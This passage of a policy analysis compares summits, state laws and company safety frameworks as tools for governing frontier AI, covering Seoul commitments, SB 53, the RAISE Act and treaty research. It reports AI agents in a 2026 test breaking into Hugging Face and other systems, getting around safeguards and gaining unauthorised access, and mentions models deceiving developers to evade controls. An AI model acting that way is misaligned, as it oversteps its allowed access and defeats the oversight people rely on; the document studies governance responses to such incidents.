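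Opinions differ on how much was lost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that the company had given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and now relied on arguments it found reasonable. He also credited the earlier policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and with shaping American state laws.

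Both accounts can be true. If a company discloses an escape clause in advance, backing out later is more honest, but the original promise was also weaker than it sounded.

Whether the change breached the Seoul text depends on how one reads the word "evolve". The clause containing it covers companies' approaches to all eight commitments, including the one not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. If "evolve" allows a change like this one, Anthropic complied with the text, because it publicly announced and explained the change, as the clause requires.

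But the clause begins by referring to the evolving state of the science, whereas Anthropic's stated reasons were about competition and regulation. The pledge has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. On the better reading, rewriting the policy did not break the pledge, but acting on the new policy could. If Anthropic responded to a close competitor by going ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep within its limits, it would break the promise it made in Seoul. There is no public evidence that it has done this.

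Even that test is weaker than it looks, because a company can also raise its limits. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026. METR's *Published company policies* still listed the July version as the latest in November. Some of those revisions may have been improvements, but anyone checking the company's conduct has to know which version applied at the time.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. METR had found both kinds of halt in the frameworks of these four companies and two others, G42 and Microsoft, which the Institute did not assess. The Institute's reviewers warned that standards will fall across the industry if each company relaxes its rules whenever a competitor does.

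Anthropic and OpenAI have each said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. Their position is at least consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, and it puts the onus back on governments to arrange a joint pause.

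### Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima code

In October 2023, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven commitments, on subjects such as risk management, security and public reporting. Individual companies signed the Seoul commitments but not the G7 code, so for more than a year there was no simple way to see who was following it.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Participating companies fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas of their work, including how they assess risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes every submission in full. Because all companies answer the same questions, readers can compare, for example, what two companies do after discovering a flaw.

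The Future of Life Institute found substantive submissions from only three of the nine companies in its index: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not reported, although they are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies had not reported either, but China is not in the G7. Participation is voluntary, so none of the six broke a rule.

The main check on companies' answers is that they are published. A journalist who knows that a company tests its models less than it claims can challenge it with its own answers, but readers have no right to see the test records, and the scheme has no penalty for false answers. The companies that answer are also likely to be those with the best practices to report. The three that reported earned the three highest overall scores in the index, so the questionnaire gives governments the least information about the developers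 they probably most need to know about.

### Why the public record can mislead

Public records can make a company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. It can also adopt a policy so vague that it is almost impossible to break, or receive credit for something it was already doing. Anthropic published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so that framework is weak evidence of what the summit achieved.

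Scores based on public disclosures can make a company look worse than it is. Detailed descriptions of how it guards its model weights would help a thief, and some of what it tells governments is confidential. In the study of the White House commitments, a company with excellent but secret security would have received the same zero as a company with no security. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful.

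California has given companies a stronger reason to follow their frameworks. Its law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and it might encourage lawyers to make the frameworks vaguer.

An outside reviewer with access to internal records could settle many questions that public documents leave open, such as when a test took place, who saw the result and whether managers acted on it. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. But these reviews compare a company's conduct with its current policy, so a company can pass without keeping a promise it has deleted from that policy.

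## Is convening more or less effective than law and company policy?

Political scientists separate three kinds of result because one can occur without the others. The output is what a meeting or a legislature writes down, such as a declaration or a statute. The outcome is what people then do differently. The impact is the change in the problem itself, which for frontier AI means a lower risk of serious harm. A summit that produces a weak agreement or none can still change what people do, and a company can keep every promise it made at a summit without making anyone safer.

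The outcomes of convening are harder to measure than its outputs, which anyone can count. A company that changes its conduct after a meeting might have done so anyway, and much of what it does is hidden.

Nobody can yet measure the impact on severe risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, and an agreement halved it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90 per cent with the agreement and 82 per cent without it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the agreement had worked.

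Near misses are more common, but the number on record depends on how hard people look for them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The review raised the number of known incidents, but it probably also made Anthropic's tests safer.

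The rest of this section therefore mostly compares outcomes: whether a summit promise became law, how quickly each kind of authority reacted to the July attack, and what international agreements have achieved in other fields.

### Did the Seoul promises lead to state laws?

The duty to publish a safety framework is the best candidate for a summit promise that became law. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies each promised to publish one. In July 2025 the duty appeared in the EU's code of practice. California and New York wrote it into law later that year, and Illinois has followed with its own statute.

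The order of events could mean that each step led to the next, or that several legislatures copied the same companies. The drafters' statements about their sources are better evidence.

New York's RAISE Act has the clearest link to Seoul. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, said it largely sought to replicate voluntary commitments, such as safety plans, that companies had made to the Biden administration and in Seoul, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. He also said companies had not lived up to their promises, and that "we're holding them to even less than what they promised".

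So the Seoul commitments may have helped produce a law partly because companies broke them. Bores argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that developers who take safety steps their competitors skip are at a disadvantage in the market. The two-state example has the same problem, and there a penalty for racing can make testing worthwhile.

Bores also had a political reason to mention the commitments. Companies find it awkward to oppose a bill that only puts their own commitments into law, which is how he described it in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. He was therefore partly trying to win support for the bill, though he is unlikely to have chosen this argument if the Seoul text had not existed.

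The EU's code is unlikely to have supplied the wording of New York's RAISE Act, because the legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, four weeks before the final code came out. The sponsors later used the European rules to argue that their bill was workable, in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, so the code may have helped to win the governor's signature.

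Velasco and colleagues' claim that the code itself drew on Seoul is plausible. They published their memo five months before the code was finished, but one of them, Yoshua Bengio, was helping to lead the drafting and was in a position to know.

The evidence from California mostly suggests that the duty in the state's bill, SB 53, did not come from the Seoul commitments. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) names three inspirations: an earlier bill, SB 1047; the EU AI Act; and a report by a working group of experts. The analysis does not mention the Seoul commitments. It does rely on the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, for much of its description of the risks, so the summits gave California's legislators some of their evidence.

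That idea was already in SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. A first offence that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up the working group. After the group reported in June 2025, Wiener's office revised his later bill, SB 53, to match the group's recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

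In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The office did not say which commitments it meant, and all four companies had made them both to the White House and in Seoul. The press release's mention of safety and security protocols fits the Seoul commitments better.

The rival explanation is that the Seoul commitments merely recorded what the leading developers already did. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, says the commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told California's legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. If this explanation is complete, the summit and the legislature both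 copied the same few companies, and the law would be much the same without the summit.

This explains the first three companies' frameworks well, but not the later ones. Nine of the twelve signatories that had a framework by December 2025 published it after the summit. These nine include Meta and Microsoft, two of the five companies that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists as covered by that law. The early frameworks were not entirely independent of convening either, since British officials had pressed developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley.

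The Seoul summit probably spread an existing practice from three companies to about a dozen, and gave New York's sponsor a list of promises to enforce. California would probably have legislated without the summit. Illinois adds little evidence either way, because its legislators could start from two existing state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that most of the rules it compared, including Seoul's, share the same four elements: a framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk reduction. This similarity makes it harder to tell which rules were copied from which.

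### What do the state laws add to a promise?

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates that this covers five to eight companies. Each must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

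The law also requires a public report on each new model and protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. This goes well beyond the Seoul commitments because it gives a public authority information about unreleased models.

But the law sets no standard for the framework itself, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

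The law is also weak at checking what happens afterwards, which is where summits are weakest. Before passing SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group wanted a stricter federal law, but the committee's account of the deleted audit requirement supports its complaint.

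The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, but the fine depends on how serious the violation is. Their stronger objection was that a revenue threshold misses small developers with dangerous models, since a model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue. They gave China's DeepSeek as an example of what a smaller company can build.

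Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. The law took effect in January 2026. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause training, partly because of competition. SB 53 does not prevent such changes, but it requires the company to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

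New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state and the sponsors agreed to reduce these to $1 million and $3 million, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). When it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

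The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of a model and might stop offering advanced models in New York. A withdrawal is less credible now that California, where many of the developers are based, has a law similar to New York's. The federal government is a bigger danger to both laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that a White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

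China imposed binding rules before its developers had written safety frameworks. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Most are about content, including political speech, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

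Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, whereas California only requires its developer to publish documents. But the Chinese measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They also have a different purpose from a frontier safety framework.

### Who responded to the Hugging Face attack, and how fast?

The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability and ended on 13 July 2026. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had never released, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

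| Response | Days after 13 July | Legal force | Did the attack cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first public statement | 8 | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's announcement of a training pause | 36 | None | Probably |
| First formal EU requests to developers | 42 | Yes, though perhaps no fine for ignoring a first request | Partly at most |
| OpenAI's technical report and an outside review | 44 | None | Yes |
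| Call for Control | 70 | None | Partly |
| Security Council meeting | 72 | None | Unclear |
| White House accord | 78 | None | Unclear |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents | 116 | Yes, with the same doubt about fines | Yes, along with other incidents |
| Paris Call | 119 | None | Partly at most |
| Bridgetown summit | 133 | None | Indirectly |

OpenAI acted first, and could change its practices faster than any government could have, because it controlled the models and needed nobody else's agreement. It paused part of its training for two weeks. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI (2026) also set out plans to strengthen the barriers around its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning, change how it trains them and centralise its response to incidents.

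The same report shows how company policy failed beforehand. OpenAI already had guardrails in its products that would have flagged the attack as unsafe and could have raised the alarm. It had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Preventing the accident would have been better than responding to it quickly, and OpenAI was well placed to prevent it.

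OpenAI also decided how much outsiders would see. It invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earlier warning signs were outside that period.

Reporting under European law worked faster than the table suggests. According to officials, OpenAI had already told the European Commission about the attack when it published its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), so the Commission knew within eight days. The other governments that later signed the Call for Control had no comparable right to a report.

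After that, the Commission was slow. It would probably have sent its August letters without the attack, though the attack may be why it asked about models breaking out of their test environments. The Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate, according to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx. On 9 October Virkkunen called a meeting of the EU's scientific panel and spoke about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

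Press reports in mid-October described new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August letters covered the same subjects, so the reports may partly describe those earlier requests. The specific questions about incidents came only on 6 November, almost four months after the attack. By then, the Commission had not announced any breach of the law.

Virkkunen told ECO in November that several American states were investigating the incidents. State attorneys general can usually demand documents and take companies to court, so these investigations could have more effect than the White House accord. SB 53 might have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, because legislators narrowed them before passing the bill, but one covers a model that deceives its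 developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That category excludes tests designed to produce deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

Punto Informatico reported that agents had also attacked Australian websites. Australia signed the Call for Control, which asks companies and governments to act but gives Australian regulators no new power over developers.

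The Call for Control is more clearly linked to the attack than any other autumn meeting or appeal. According to cash, its signatories wrote that advanced systems had recently got around safeguards, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real networks. This closely matches what happened in July. But Støre was also responding to warnings from AI researchers.

The Paris Call grew out of talks at the G7 summit in June, before the attack, though the summer's events may have strengthened its promises on early warning. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reports that its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed that AI needs a clear and predictable regulatory framework. A government that wants to legislate can now quote that agreement to the companies, as Bores did with the Seoul commitments.

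Comparing the speed of convening and company policy is somewhat unfair, because a company has to persuade only its own managers, while an international appeal needs many governments to agree. Still, governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents 153 days after Chernobyl. To match that pace, they would have to adopt a treaty on escaped AI agents by 13 December 2026, and none of the autumn texts opened negotiations on one.

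### What does the record of treaties suggest?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* is both the title and the conclusion of a 2022 paper by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues. This is despite treaties being legally binding, which ought to make them a stronger tool than summit declarations. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved, Hoffman explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

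Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but treaties in other fields, such as the environment and human rights, mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators controlled that seemed able to improve the results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to consider including them.

Hoffman and colleagues found that countries often fail to achieve the aims of treaties they are legally bound by, which suggests that a non-binding declaration would do worse. But they also found that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation and norms, as governments come to regard certain conduct as normal, and less through slow legal processes. Regular meetings can also shape norms to some extent. The study is a stronger argument against appeals with no follow-up than against a network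 of institutes whose staff test models together every year.

The 224 studies cover only treaties that researchers chose to evaluate and could measure, and these may not be typical. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental agreements, mistakenly says the analysis covered 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties that exist. Governments are also more willing to accept penalties in a treaty they already intend to keep, so enforcement may not fully explain why treaties with penalties succeed.

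Trade agreements are easier to enforce than AI safety agreements. A government can respond to an illegal tariff with its own tariff, but releasing another unsafe model is not a useful response to the release of the first. The government could instead restrict the developer's access to its market. An AI agreement would then work more like a trade agreement, if enough large markets took part.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the most encouraging case outside trade. It phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clear scope. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Its members set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and they could vote to tighten the cuts to chemicals already on the list without waiting for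 every country to ratify a new treaty.

An agreement on frontier AI could borrow all of these features. Governments could make market access depend on agreed tests, pay for testers in poorer countries, and update capability thresholds by vote. Frontier AI also has few large producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did.

But manufacturers could develop and sell substitutes for the chemicals, while a developer that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing equally profitable to replace it. Governments could also check the protocol's outcome using figures for how much of each chemical factories made, and its impact using measurements of the chemicals in the air and the state of the ozone layer. There is no comparable way to measure whether the risk from frontier AI has fallen.

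### How do the three compare?

Law is stronger than convening or company policy when a capable regulator has authority over the developer, because the duty remains when the developer's interests change. But the first results in California and Europe are modest, and neither authority has yet shown that it will impose a large penalty for breaking its frontier AI rules. Company policy is the only one of the three that can stop a dangerous test within minutes, but it depends on managers who may lose money by enforcing it.

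Convening is less effective than law or company policy at controlling a particular model. It is more useful for spreading a practice to companies that lack it and for reaching governments that no single law covers. Its best result so far is the spread of safety frameworks, which depended on the companies that had written the first ones. That spread became harder to reverse once legislatures took up the frameworks. A summit therefore deserves some credit for what any resulting law achieves, but it may do more harm than good if the host holds it instead of passing a law that it could have passed.

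| | Convening | Law | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can produce a text within weeks, but the first joint appeal after the July attack took 70 days | Takes years to pass; officials can then act at once, though the EU took 116 days to send specific questions | Can change within hours; OpenAI announced its pause after 36 days |
| Coverage | Any state or company willing to take part | Developers in the jurisdiction that meet the legal definition; rules in the EU and China may miss models still in testing | One company, including its unreleased models |
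| Enforceability | Public embarrassment | Fines in the EU and California, and in New York from 2027; China can also block a public launch | Managers can discipline staff or stop a release, but can also waive the rule |
| Access to information | What participants choose to share | The EU can demand documents and access to models; California receives confidential risk summaries; China assesses services before launch | Fullest access, though OpenAI still missed warning signs |
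| Durability | Depends on the next host; the Seoul plan for thresholds disappeared within nine months | Lasts until legislators or courts change it, but state laws face federal opposition | Managers can rewrite it at any time; Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 |
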